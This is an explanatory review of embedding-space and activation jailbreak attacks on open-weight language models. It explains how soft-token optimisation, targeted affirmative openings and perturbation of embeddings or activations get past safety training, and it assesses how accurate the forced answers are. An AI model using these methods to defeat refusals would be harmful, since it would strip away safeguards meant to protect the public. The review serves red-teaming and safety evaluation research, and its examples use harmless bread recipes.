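# Is the harmful content produced by embedding-space attacks accurate and useful?

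## What is an embedding-space attack, and what would make its output accurate?

An embedding-space attack makes a language model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker alters the numbers the model computes with, rather than the wording of the request. These attacks work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download. Researchers use them to test how well safety training holds up and to find out what a model knows. Published success rates are close to 100%, but they measure how often models complied, and a compliant answer can be entirely wrong.

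### From words to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A fixed table gives each token in the vocabulary its own vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding, and the network's layers work only on these vectors. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

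The embedding table has one vector per token, so it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible vectors. The model can also process vectors that aren't in the table. A soft token is an input vector that need not match any entry in the table, so nobody could type one.

Developers first train a model on vast amounts of internet text, which includes plenty of objectionable material, and then fine-tune it (train it further, on a narrower aim) to refuse harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this fine-tuning as after-the-fact repair of models "already capable of generating harmful content". That description implies that the model still has the harmful knowledge after fine-tuning, but not that it will reproduce the knowledge intact once the refusal is removed.

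The attacker needs the weights for two reasons. Public chat services accept text, and no text corresponds to a soft token. Finding a soft token that works also takes gradients, which means calculating, back through every layer, how a small change in each input number would change the output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) points out that each model has its own embedding space, so the attacker can't work out the vectors on one model and use them on another. The attack doesn't change the weights, so any facts in the output have to come from what the model had already learned, unless the attacker has written the answer into the target.

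### What the attack optimises

In the version that Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, developed, the attacker appends a few soft tokens to the request and adjusts them over and over to make a chosen piece of text more likely. Written out, the objective is:

minimise over a:  L(a) = −[ log p(y₁ | x, a) + log p(y₂ | x, a, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, a, y₁ … yₘ₋₁) ]

Here x stands for the embeddings of the request, and a for the soft tokens, the only thing the attacker changes. The tokens y₁ to yₘ make up the target response, the text the attacker wants the model to produce. Each p is the probability that the model assigns to one target token, given the request, the soft tokens and the preceding target tokens. The sum L is the cross-entropy of the target, and it approaches zero as the probability of the target text approaches one.

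For example, the target might be three harmless tokens, "Sure", "here" and "is". If a model that is about to refuse gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5, L is about 8.3, using natural logarithms. If the soft tokens raise the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, L falls to about 0.2 and the attack has nearly reached its objective. Neither value of L depends on what the model writes after "is".

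Zou and colleagues, who attacked with ordinary text rather than soft tokens, considered making a complete harmful answer the target. They decided against it because a request usually has many suitable answers, some more natural for a given model than others, and because a complete answer fits only one request. Instead, they targeted an affirmative opening that repeats the request (in a harmless case, "Sure, here is how to bake bread") and left the rest unspecified, hoping that a model that had begun to comply would continue. Schwinn and colleagues took the same approach. They call the opening the "target" and the text after it the "goal", and they leave the goal out of the optimisation.

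A model made to open with an affirmative phrase often goes on to give the harmful answer, but a lower loss does not guarantee a better answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, call the affirmative objective inconsistent for this reason. In one of their examples, the attack made the target opening more than 60% likely, but the model then finished its answer harmlessly. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, labelled 800 attacked answers by hand and found that outright refusals fell as the loss fell. However, incomplete answers and answers unfaithful to the request replaced them, so over 80% of attacks still failed. One unfaithful answer, for example, responded to a violent request with sarcastic gardening advice. They then skipped the optimiser and wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves, which makes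 the loss zero by construction. This eliminated refusals, but incomplete and unfaithful answers remained common.

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes an older attack whose only objective was to make a list of stock refusal phrases unlikely. The Llama 2 models met that objective but still refused, in Shakespearean English: "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". All these attacks used text or prefilled openings, so their failure rates may not carry over to embedding-space attacks, whose soft tokens stay in the input for the whole answer and may keep pushing the model towards compliance. But embedding-space attacks have the same objective, so they too can meet it without making the model comply.

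In an individual attack, the attacker fits separate soft tokens to each request, using a target specific to that request. In a universal attack, the attacker fits one set of soft tokens to lower the average of L over a collection of requests, and the main test is whether it also works on requests outside that collection. Schwinn and colleagues fitted universal attacks to half of HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and tried them on the other half. On the three models for which the paper reports this result, graders counted between 91.6% and 97.5% of the answers as harmful. The difference between the two kinds of attack matters for accuracy because soft tokens fitted to a single request could in principle pick up quirks of that request and its target, whereas a universal set holds nothing specific to a request it was never fitted to.

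Schwinn and colleagues, who invented the attack, also worried about this kind of overfitting. They explain in the preprint of their paper that they left the request's own embeddings unchanged because attacking those might overfit and reduce the quality of the text.

### Six levels of quality

"The attack worked" can mean several things, which the table illustrates with answers to a request for a bread recipe. Each answer meets the standard for its own level but not for the level below it in the table.

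| Level | What it requires | An answer that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | The model does not decline | "Sure, here is how to bake bread bread oven the the bread bread" |
| Fluency | The text reads as normal language | "Sure, here is how to bake bread. A good toaster has wide slots and browns both sides evenly." |
| Relevance | The text addresses the request | "Stir the yeast into boiling water to wake it up, then add the flour." (Boiling water kills yeast.) |
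| Factual correctness | What the text asserts is true | "Bread needs flour, water, salt and yeast. Knead the dough, let it rise and bake it in a hot oven." |
| Operational validity | The instructions are relevant, correct, in working order and complete enough to follow | "Mix 500 g flour, 325 g water, 10 g salt and 7 g dried yeast. Knead for ten minutes, let the dough double in size, shape it, let it rise again and bake at 220 °C for 35 minutes." |
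| Real advantage | The reader gains something that other sources would not easily have given | None: this is the top level. A correct diagnosis of why one particular baker's loaves keep collapsing might reach it. |

The working recipe stops short of real advantage because much the same text is on the back of a flour packet.

The middle of this scale follows *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is any technique for getting round a model's refusals. The paper treats success as a range from non-refusal to "operational", which requires an answer to be relevant, factually correct, correctly ordered and sufficiently complete. Ordering is easy to overlook, but a bread recipe made of correct steps still fails if it puts baking before kneading and rising. To isolate the effect of order, Wu and colleagues took 137 how-to procedures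 from wikiHow and, without rewording any step, presented each in its original order, in a different order that still works, and in one that breaks a dependency between steps. Order is often relevant, since 39.9% of the 807 answers they sampled from five jailbreak benchmarks were multi-step procedures.

Completeness is harder to define. Wu and colleagues found that instructions such as "drill a hole" and "tighten until secure" could pass their own checks. These instructions contain nothing false, but a reader who does not already know the job could not act on them.

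Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a different scale in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, sorting answers into rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful, incorrect and successful. They check for detail before truth, so they would label the vague bread answer in the table unhelpful without checking whether it was true. Their scheme has no category for real advantage, which graders rarely assess. Zhu and colleagues do comment on it in a footnote, where they say that none of the models they attacked gave materially harmful information beyond what the wider internet already offers.

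An output can fail a lower level and still pass a higher one. A bread recipe in broken English would fail on fluency, but its quantities, times and temperatures could still produce a loaf. The higher levels also don't suit every harmful request. A harassing message has no correct answer, and it can do harm without containing a true statement. Wu and colleagues hold that a model should refuse some requests outright, including those for weapons of mass destruction, so even a useless reply is a policy failure. They separate that failure from what the reply would enable someone to do, which accuracy affects.

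### What the usual measures count

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a grader marks the model's answer as harmful compliance. The grader, often called a judge, may be a person, a classifier trained for the purpose, or another language model with written instructions. The crudest automatic grader checks for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" and "I can't assist" and counts any answer without them as a success.

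An attack's measured ASR can depend heavily on how the answers are graded. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack of Schwinn and colleagues as a baseline for its own, using a small Llama 3.2 model and 520 requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Phrase-matching, which counts an answer as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase, gave an ASR of 82.69%. Requiring two language-model judges to agree that an answer was harmful gave 18.08%. On Llama 2, phrase-matching gave the lower figure, 40.58% compared with 49.23% from the two judges, since a harmful answer may well contain a phrase from the refusal list.

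More careful graders also disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that six of them differ substantially in how well they match human labels, even with the same underlying judge model. Each failed answer that a grader mistakenly passes inflates the attack success rate (ASR). The rules for what counts as a success also vary. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) classifies answers as safe, unsafe or degenerate, and counts a loop of repeated harmful content as unsafe.

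Schwinn and colleagues mostly report a cumulative attack success rate (ASR), which counts a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. They graded the output at 20 points during each optimisation and reached a cumulative ASR of 100% on every model they attacked. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98.8% of the time. Successive stages of one optimisation are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. A user who did not know the right answer would still have to work out which of the 20 outputs to believe. The graded texts were also short, at 100 tokens after the target opening. That is perhaps 75 English words, enough for a bread recipe written at a normal pace to get only about as far as the first rise.

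Schwinn and colleagues measured the quality of the text by its perplexity, which is calculated from cross-entropy, as the attack objective is. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy per token. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and it rises as the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. Low perplexity therefore means that the text is predictable, but predictable text can be wrong or useless. The advice to put yeast in boiling water is wrong but is an ordinary English sentence, and a phrase repeated forty times is even more predictable.

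The measurements cover only fluency and, through the grader, some version of relevance. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether aiming for an affirmative opening makes a model hallucinate more, that is, state falsehoods as though they were facts. They call this a common limitation of work on such attacks, where a coherent reply generally counts as a success while "the correctness of the response is not evaluated".

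The output could plausibly be accurate or inaccurate. The attack leaves the model's weights unchanged, so nothing it learned is deleted, and once it starts to comply it may answer as it would any ordinary request. But the soft tokens are inputs that did not occur in its training data, and they may disrupt more than the refusal. Even if they did no damage, the target opening could still cause errors. Starting with "Sure, here is" prevents the model from opening with "I don't know" as well as "I won't", so it will start to answer even when it lacks the information.

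## Do the forced answers stay fluent and on topic?

Forced answers are often fluent, and the more careful attacks keep most of them on topic. The evidence for soft tokens themselves is weaker than success rates near 100% suggest, because the original experiments measured writing quality with tools that can't distinguish a good answer from text that repeats itself or from a fluent answer to a different request.

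### The original experiments

Schwinn and colleagues mostly attacked chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (7B or 8B): Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, and versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened by circuit breaking. This defence trains a model to disrupt its own internal state once it starts producing harmful text. The requests were HarmBench's "standard" behaviours, and the grader was HarmBench's classifier, a 13B Llama 2 model further trained to label answers as harmful or not. Each attack ran for 200 optimisation steps with a check every 10 steps, or for 2,000 steps with a check every 100 on the hardened models. The cumulative ASR was 100% for all five models, and for a 70B Llama 3 in a separate run.

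On unseen requests, the universal attacks scored 91.6% on Llama 2, 96.25% on the hardened Llama 3 and 97.5% on the hardened Mistral. These scores are weaker evidence that the answers stay on topic than they first seem. The soft tokens can't have supplied the topic, but the target response could have, because it repeats the request and the model started writing straight after it.

HarmBench's classifier tests answers only up to the relevance level of the six-level quality scale. It checks whether an answer contains the requested harm, but it cannot check the facts.

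### What low perplexity leaves open

To test whether the attack made the writing worse, Schwinn and colleagues computed the perplexity of the answers, excluding the request and the target. They scored each model's answers with its base model, the version before fine-tuning for chat. To the researchers' surprise, attacked answers had lower perplexity than normal ones on every model, with the widest gap on Mistral.

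The paper picks out sample answers with a reported perplexity below 0.5, but perplexity can't fall below 1, the score for predicting every token with certainty. The published values may be average cross-entropies, in which case 0.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.65. The answers would still rank in the same order, because perplexity rises with cross-entropy, but the values can't be compared with perplexities from other papers.

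Repetitive text scores very well on perplexity, whatever the scale, because it is easy to predict. For example, a 100-token answer might just repeat an eight-token phrase about bread. If the scoring model gives each token a probability of 0.05 the first time through and 0.98 after that, the perplexity is about 1.3. A sound recipe whose typical token has a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5, which is a much worse score. Stock phrases such as "here is a step-by-step guide" also get low perplexity because they are predictable.

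The optimisation usually started from a row of exclamation marks. According to the appendix, starting from one repeated character often made the model loop, repeating that character in its output. For the hardened models, the researchers started from English sentences urging the model to follow instructions, because this produced better answers.

The normal answers were also a poor baseline. A well-guarded chat model like Llama 2 refuses most HarmBench requests, so the comparison is largely between instructions and refusals. The base model was not trained to refuse, and it may well assign a lower probability to a polite refusal than to the opening of a how-to guide. A fairer test would compare attacked answers with the same model's ordinary answers to harmless requests for instructions, such as recipes.

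Factual errors barely change perplexity. Suppose a 100-token bread recipe has a perplexity of 5, and the scoring model gives the right oven temperature a probability of 0.5 and a temperature too low to bake the bread 0.05. Swapping in the wrong temperature adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the total cross-entropy. That is 0.023 per token, which raises the perplexity only from 5 to about 5.1, even though the error ruins the bread. If the scoring model has learned the wrong temperature, the error lowers the perplexity. Perplexity therefore tests only fluency, and the loops make it unreliable even for that.

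### What a toxicity score picks up

The other automatic measure was toxic-bert, a small classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion comments that people had labelled for insults, threats and obscenity. It scores text from 0 to 1. On Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues found much higher toxicity in attacked answers than in normal ones (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻³⁴ on a Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of two sets of scores). The evidence was weaker on Mistral (p ≈ 0.007), and there was no significant difference on Vicuna (p ≈ 0.73), although the attack had succeeded on every request there too. Perhaps Vicuna refused so little without the attack that its normal answers were already toxic. On Llama 2, toxic answers (those scoring above 0.1) were also more common when the attack's loss was lower.

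A classifier trained on abusive comments responds to hostile language. Dangerous instructions can be written in a neutral tone, without insults or threats, so they may score close to zero whether or not they would work, while a furious rant with no information in it scores high. The score is informative for harassment, where tone is part of the harm, but for technical requests it doesn't correspond to any of the six levels. It also can't reliably show that the model didn't refuse, since a refusal that repeats the offensive words of the request could pass a threshold as low as 0.1.

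The paper recommends looking for low perplexity together with high toxicity to find answers that are probably harmful, and it prints three randomly chosen answers that passed this filter. One is off topic, because it responds to a request about a violent crime with a fluent guide to fraud. Another is a ransom email with a sentence that makes no sense, in which the kidnappers claim to have "killed one of their fingers".

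### When people read the answers

Better measurements of quality come from an attack that works deeper inside the model. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, altered activations, the vectors that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They ran 140 malicious and 140 safe instructions through a model and trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell the two apart:

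P(malicious) = sigmoid(w · e + b)

Here e is the activation vector, w and b are what the classifier learns, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Wherever the classifier is more than 90% accurate, the SCAV attack moves e along the direction of w by the smallest distance that brings P down to 0.01%. P changes fastest in that direction, so this is the smallest change that makes e look safe instead of malicious to the classifier. The researchers wanted a small change because larger ones tend to produce repetitive or irrelevant text.

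They scored the answers in four ways. They searched for refusal phrases to measure non-refusal. "Answer" means that the text gives some information related to the request, which is a low bar for relevance (the grading instructions describe the requirements as "not strict"). "Useful" means that the person who made the request would act on the answer immediately, so it measures whether the answer appears complete. "Language flaws" covers repetition, vagueness and mixtures of refusal and help, so it measures slightly more than fluency.

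Six people rated the 7B Llama 2's answers to 100 harmful requests, 50 from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT. Three of them judged each answer. The table shows the majority verdicts for SCAV and two earlier activation attacks, JRE and RepE, which choose the direction of the change less precisely.

| Attack | Relevant answer (AdvBench / StrongREJECT) | Useful | Language flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRE | 66% / 62% | 60% / 42% | 64% / 68% |
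| RepE | 88% / 94% | 82% / 82% | 36% / 26% |
| SCAV | 100% / 96% | 92% / 90% | 12% / 8% |

All three attacks change activations in the same model, but the share of flawed answers ranges from about a tenth to two thirds. The damage to the prose evidently depends on how much the attack disturbs besides refusal. A search for refusal phrases would have missed most of this damage, since it scored JRE at 80% on AdvBench and 90% on StrongREJECT.

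Xu and colleagues then used GPT-4 to grade the answers SCAV produced from seven open-weight models, mostly 7B to 13B. On average, almost 100% of answers contained no refusal phrase, about 92% were relevant, 84% (AdvBench) and 90% (StrongREJECT) were useful, and 12% to 13% had language flaws. The weakest result came from Qwen 1.5 7B on AdvBench, where no answer contained a refusal phrase but only 78% of answers were relevant and 66% were useful. GPT-4's grades may be slightly generous, since it found language flaws in 2% of the SCAV answers from Llama 2 7B on AdvBench, while the human raters found them in 12%.

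Neither the people nor GPT-4 checked whether the answers were true. The "useful" score doesn't measure factual correctness, because a wrong answer can seem useful to a reader who doesn't know the subject. For example, someone who has never baked would follow advice to stir yeast into boiling water, which kills the yeast. The raters were told to imagine that they had asked the question and needed the knowledge, which put them in the position of the reader least able to notice a mistake.

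SCAV also doesn't change the input vectors, and it isn't optimized to produce an opening such as "Sure, here is". Its results are good evidence that a model can stop refusing and still write well, but they don't establish that soft tokens have the same effect.

### Changing the vectors of the request itself

*Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters the embeddings of suspicious words in the request. It adds no soft tokens and has no target response. The researchers used 50 words that made Llama 2 refuse and 50 that did not to learn a linear map that splits a word's embedding into one "toxicity" number and a remainder. The attack reduces the number, inverts the map and gives the model the altered embedding. GPT-4o then checks the answer. If the answer is a refusal,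 the attack reduces the number further, and if it is off topic, the attack reduces the number less. This repeats for up to 50 rounds.

Answers drift off topic because the number that encodes toxicity also encodes part of the word's meaning. In one failure, a request about making a bomb led to a fluent recipe for a martini with Bombay Sapphire gin, apparently because the altered embedding had ended up near "Bombay". In a rarer failure (0.7% of 2,000 cases), a request for help with illegal tax avoidance produced sentences about filing returns correctly, each beginning "Teach people how to". The paper gives no rate for the first kind of failure.

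The attack had an average success rate (ASR) of 88.61% on AdvBench's 520 requests across five models from 3B to 13B. GPT-4o graded the answers, and an answer had to stay on the subject of the request to count as a success, so the ASR also measures relevance. But GPT-4o had also guided the search, so it was grading answers it had already accepted as neither refusals nor digressions. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it during the search with simple keyword rules, the average ASR fell to 36%. An on-topic answer seems to exist for most requests, but finding it takes repeated attempts and a capable model to check them.

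The altered embeddings also made the models less accurate on ordinary questions. Average accuracy fell by 7.77 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 5.63 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Gemma 2 9B, the model with the highest ASR (95.19%), also lost the most accuracy, dropping from 72% to 57% on MMLU. Both benchmarks measure factual correctness, but not for forced answers. The attack altered an average of only 3.2% of the input tokens in the benchmark questions, whereas in a harmful request it alters the words that carry the subject.

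### Reruns on newer models

Three groups have since rerun the soft-token attack, mostly on newer models, and none reproduced the 100% success rate on every model. Zhang and colleagues measured rates between 41.92% and 89.23% across models. They report that capable models such as Qwen 2.5 7B often repeated the target opening and then added a safety disclaimer. They stopped each optimisation early to save time, which may have lowered their success rates.

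Li and colleagues also ran the attack on 320 HarmBench requests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same judges as on AdvBench, each graded one full answer per request. Both rated the answer harmful for 39.38% of requests on Llama 2 7B, 33.44% on Vicuna 7B, 24.06% on Qwen3 4B and 16.88% on Llama 3.2 3B. Across the two benchmarks and all four models, both judges rated 1,049 answers harmful. They both rated about as many, 1,093, safe even though those answers contained no refusal phrase.

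The researchers read such cases from several attacks and found loops, refusals in Chinese, screenplays in place of the requested material and tidy lists of irrelevant items. One answer to a request about explosives listed flour, water, salt, baking powder and baking soda as the ingredients. It came from the researchers' own attack, which optimises the embeddings of the request rather than adding soft tokens. They argue that this attack keeps roughly four fifths of answers on topic, but that total includes some outright refusals and the answers on which the judges disagreed. Both judges confirmed harmful content in 63.6% of answers.

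The rerun by Dubey and colleagues was more lenient. It ran each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests 20 times and counted one harmful answer as success. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and the researchers checked every one it marked unsafe. The soft-token attack's success rate ranged from 58% on Llama 3.1 8B to 100% on SmolLM3 3B. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests with no attack, but to only 70% with soft tokens. There were hardly any refusals for the attack to remove, so it must have turned some harmful answers into something else. The paper doesn't break down what they became, but the drop is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that soft tokens can themselves damage a model's answers.

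These lower figures don't refute the original 100%, because the later groups used different models and settings. Li and colleagues also gave the attack one chance per request instead of 20, and used stricter graders who read the whole answer. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

Nearly all the evidence on quality comes from small models, mostly between 1.5B and 9B parameters, with a few at 13B. Schwinn and colleagues also attacked a 70B model, but they reported only the attack's success rate, not the quality of the writing. Later soft-token work has used models of similar size. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), for example, used models from about 1B to 15B. A larger model would probably write more fluently under attack and have more factual knowledge, but these measurements can't confirm either.

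## What happens to the answer as the attack gets stronger?

An attacker can strengthen an embedding-space attack by moving the vectors further, adding soft tokens or running the optimisation for longer. Extra strength removes refusals up to a point, after which answers tend to drift off topic or become repetitive. The evidence for this decline is fairly clear for larger changes and longer runs, but mixed for soft tokens. No experiment has yet tracked whether harmful answers become more or less accurate as the attack gets stronger.

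### Moving the vectors further

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of perturbation size in *Embedding Poisoning*. They took ten harmful questions, one from each JailbreakBench category, and altered their embeddings by hand before giving them to Llama 2 7B. They used no soft tokens or target response. For each question, they picked one embedding dimension at random and added the same amount to it for every token. The amount ran from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.005, which gave about 1,200 settings per question.

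The researchers sorted the answers into six types. The examples in the table are invented and involve a hypothetical model trained to refuse requests for bread recipes.

| Response type | Region | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Refusal | "I cannot help with baking bread." |
| Part deviation | Mixed | "Bread is a staple food made from dough." |
| Total harmful | Mixed | "Mix flour, water, salt and yeast, then knead the dough." |
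| Deviation but harmful | Mixed | "To make pizza dough, mix flour, water, oil and yeast." |
| Total deviation | Drift | "A beard is the hair that grows on the chin and cheeks." |
| Glitch | Drift | "the dough the dough the dough the dough" |

Small changes left the refusals in place. Larger ones led to a mixed region, which Yuan and colleagues call "uncertain", and the largest led to drift and unreadable text. This order held whether the researchers added to the number or subtracted from it. Within the mixed region, though, the three types appeared in no clear order, so a slightly larger change could turn a harmful answer into a harmless generality.

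The table's jump from "bread" to "beard" is based on a real pattern. In one case the model treated "torture" as "turtle", and in another it tried to define an unusual word from the question instead of answering. The unreadable answers included repeated sentences, sometimes with a few words swapped, and endless loops of characters. None of the six types depends on whether an answer is true. "Total harmful" means only that the answer gives the requested kind of content, which is the relevance level of the quality scale.

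Yuan and colleagues suggest that some dimensions of an embedding carry a "malicious component", which triggers the refusal, while the others carry the rest of the meaning. A moderate change would then push the malicious component outside the range that safety training covers and leave the meaning intact. They cite as support that changes in both directions worked. But they chose the dimensions at random, and when they tried nine more, all three regions appeared every time. If only certain dimensions carried the malicious component, random choices should often have missed them. Perhaps refusal depends on finer details of the input than the topic does, so almost any disturbance, as it grows, stops the refusal before it changes the topic. The experiment can't decide between these explanations because the researchers didn't measure the two components separately.

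Ten questions and one model are also a small basis for a general rule. In a larger test, the researchers attacked six models with 150 requests, changing only the most dangerous word in each. The average change that worked was 0.12 on Llama 3.1 8B and 45.48 on Gemma 7B, so a change of a given size may be far too strong for one model and too weak for another. The average success rate was 96.43%, after about 42 queries per request. This shows that a workable size nearly always exists, but the test didn't measure how wide the mixed region is, because the researchers stopped at the first answer that their classifiers marked as harmful.

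Size matters in optimised attacks too. Schwinn and colleagues attacked an unlearned model, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and checked its answers against the right ones. Larger changes went with higher perplexity and fewer correct answers. This is a correlation across attacks, and size is hard to separate from the other kinds of strength. In their method, each optimisation step moves every number in every soft token up or down by the same small amount, α. After t steps with k soft tokens of d numbers each, the overall change (its Euclidean length) has a ceiling:

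size ≤ α × t × √(k × d)

Doubling the number of steps doubles the maximum size of the perturbation, and so does quadrupling the number of soft tokens. Researchers who vary the steps or the tokens without recording the perturbation's size could therefore attribute the damage to the wrong factor.

### Adding soft tokens

Each embedding in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so 20 soft tokens give the attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust to fit a target that may be only a dozen tokens long. That is enough to force some long, exact strings out of a model. The attacker may also find vectors that produce the target opening without making the model more likely or able to continue. Schwinn and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the attack fits the target so closely that its effect doesn't carry over to the text that follows.

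The preprint of their paper has the most detailed figures on compliance. The table gives the success rates of universal attacks at the last optimisation step, both on the requests used to fit the soft tokens and on the half held back for testing.

| Model and requests | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, fitted requests | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Llama 2, unseen requests | 90.8% | 67.3% | 79.6% |
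| Vicuna, fitted requests | 85.4% | 87.1% | 71.2% |
| Vicuna, unseen requests | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |

On Llama 2, extra tokens helped the attack on the requests it was fitted to and hurt it on unseen ones, which looks like overfitting. But overfitting can't explain why the one-token attack did better on unseen requests than on fitted ones. The attacks in the two rows also ran for different numbers of steps, because fitting to fewer requests took fewer. On Mistral, the number of tokens made almost no difference. The cumulative ASR of individual attacks on Llama 2 rose from 89.4% with one token to 100% with 20.

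These success rates come from phrase-matching, which would count a model looping "the dough the dough" as a success. Extra soft tokens could therefore have damaged the text without lowering the success rate.

The Harry Potter questions are a stricter test, because an answer had to contain the right fact. Recall tended to fall as Schwinn and colleagues added soft tokens, and universal attacks beat individual ones at every number of tokens they tried. That fits the overfitting explanation, since a universal attack can't tailor its vectors to one question. With one soft token, the universal attack recovered 30.9% of the answers and the individual attacks 25.5%. The test had only 55 questions, so that gap is three answers, and its consistent direction across token counts is more persuasive than its size.

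### Running the optimisation for longer

According to the preprint, soft tokens from the last step did worse than those from earlier steps in every test on unseen requests. On Llama 2 with five soft tokens, the attack succeeded on 98.8% of unseen requests at some point during the run but on only 67.3% at the end. When Schwinn and colleagues fitted the same attack to a quarter of the requests instead of half, the final figure rose to 89.0%, which they expected was due to the shorter optimisation. But with 20 soft tokens, the same change lowered the final figure from 79.6% to 66.9%, so the number of steps can't fully explain the results.

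Schwinn and colleagues did not change the embeddings of the request itself, for fear of overfitting. In *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the team behind SCAV) removed the request entirely. They started from random input and optimised all of it until a 7B Llama model produced the target opening, to which they had added "Step 1". The topic of the answer could therefore come only from the target.

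They checked the output after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps. They counted an answer as a success if it began with the target, it contained no refusal phrase, and at most half of its remaining tokens were repeated. The table shows the results for inputs that began as random vectors close to the average of the model's vocabulary.

| Input length | After 100 steps | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
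| 1 vector | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 vectors | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 100 vectors | 72% | 38% | 18% |

The longest input lost three quarters of its successes between 100 and 1,000 steps, while the single vector lost almost none after its peak. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, which they saw mainly as repetition. This difference is the clearest evidence that a long input and long optimisation damage the answer more together than either does alone.

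To fix this, they kept each number within a set number of standard deviations of the vocabulary's average. For inputs of 40 vectors, half of them starting as real tokens, this raised success after 1,000 steps from 62% to 83%. For 100 vectors, success rose from 30% to 60%. But with a single vector, a tight limit gave only 8% success after 1,000 steps, while a much looser one gave 95%. Evidently a change can be too small for the attack to work, and it can also be too large to leave the answer intact, as in the experiment with disturbed embeddings.

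The success rule is better than phrase-matching because it excludes text that loops. But it doesn't exclude irrelevant text, which the researchers also list among the failures they observed. A model that produced the target opening and then wrote a fluent page on an unrelated topic would pass. The true decline could be steeper than the table shows if the answers also drifted off topic, and the paper doesn't count such answers separately.

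Average perplexity might not have shown the decline at all. Repetitive loops lower perplexity and strings of random characters raise it, so a set of answers containing both could have a normal average.

### How lower loss can go with more toxic answers

Schwinn and colleagues also found that Llama 2's answers were more toxic when the attack's loss was lower. Longer optimisation lowers the loss, so this seems to conflict with the overfitting, but both can be true if the quality of the answer rises and then falls. Most of the drop in loss happens while the model moves from refusal to compliance, and toxicity rises at the same time. Overfitting comes later, when the target is already almost certain and the loss can't fall much further. The researchers grouped the losses into five bins, the lowest from 0 to 0.2, and that bin could include both attacks that had only just reached their target and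 attacks that had run far past it.

The toxicity result is also a count of toxic answers, not a share. If the lowest bin had 40 toxic answers out of 400, it would have a higher count than a bin with 10 out of 50, although its rate would be half as high. The toxicity classifier also responds to hostile wording, so an insult repeated twenty times is still toxic, whereas an answer that gets a fact about Harry Potter only partly right is wrong.

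Research on text attacks suggests that more optimisation need not make the answers more harmful. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five such attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step, drew many answers from each prompt and scored them for harm from 0 to 1. Many common ways of optimising had little effect on how harmful the answers were. If the same is true of soft tokens once the model stops refusing, extra steps bring little benefit and risk overfitting.

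Answers don't always get worse as an attack gets stronger. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a text attack that adjusts itself in response to the target model's answers. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a judge's harm scores kept rising as the attack continued, and the answers stayed fluent. This attack doesn't optimise for a fixed opening, so it has no single string to overfit. *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar trend for models that take images as well as text as input. The researchers altered an image over as many as 5,000 steps, and toxicity and attack success generally rose with more steps. Neither result involves soft tokens, and neither paper's harm scores measure whether the answers were correct. But the results suggest that whether answers get worse depends on what an attack optimises as well as how long it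 runs.

### Models trained to become incoherent

Circuit breakers make the link between success and quality especially important, because this defence is meant to ruin the text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tuned models on two sets of examples. On harmful text, they penalised any similarity between the model's new internal vectors and its original ones:

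penalty = max(0, cos(r_original, r_new))

Here r is the vector at a chosen layer, and cos is the cosine of the angle between its two versions. The penalty reaches zero when they are at right angles. A second penalty kept the new vectors close to the old ones on ordinary text. Once the model starts writing harmful content, its output should turn into a refusal or nonsense.

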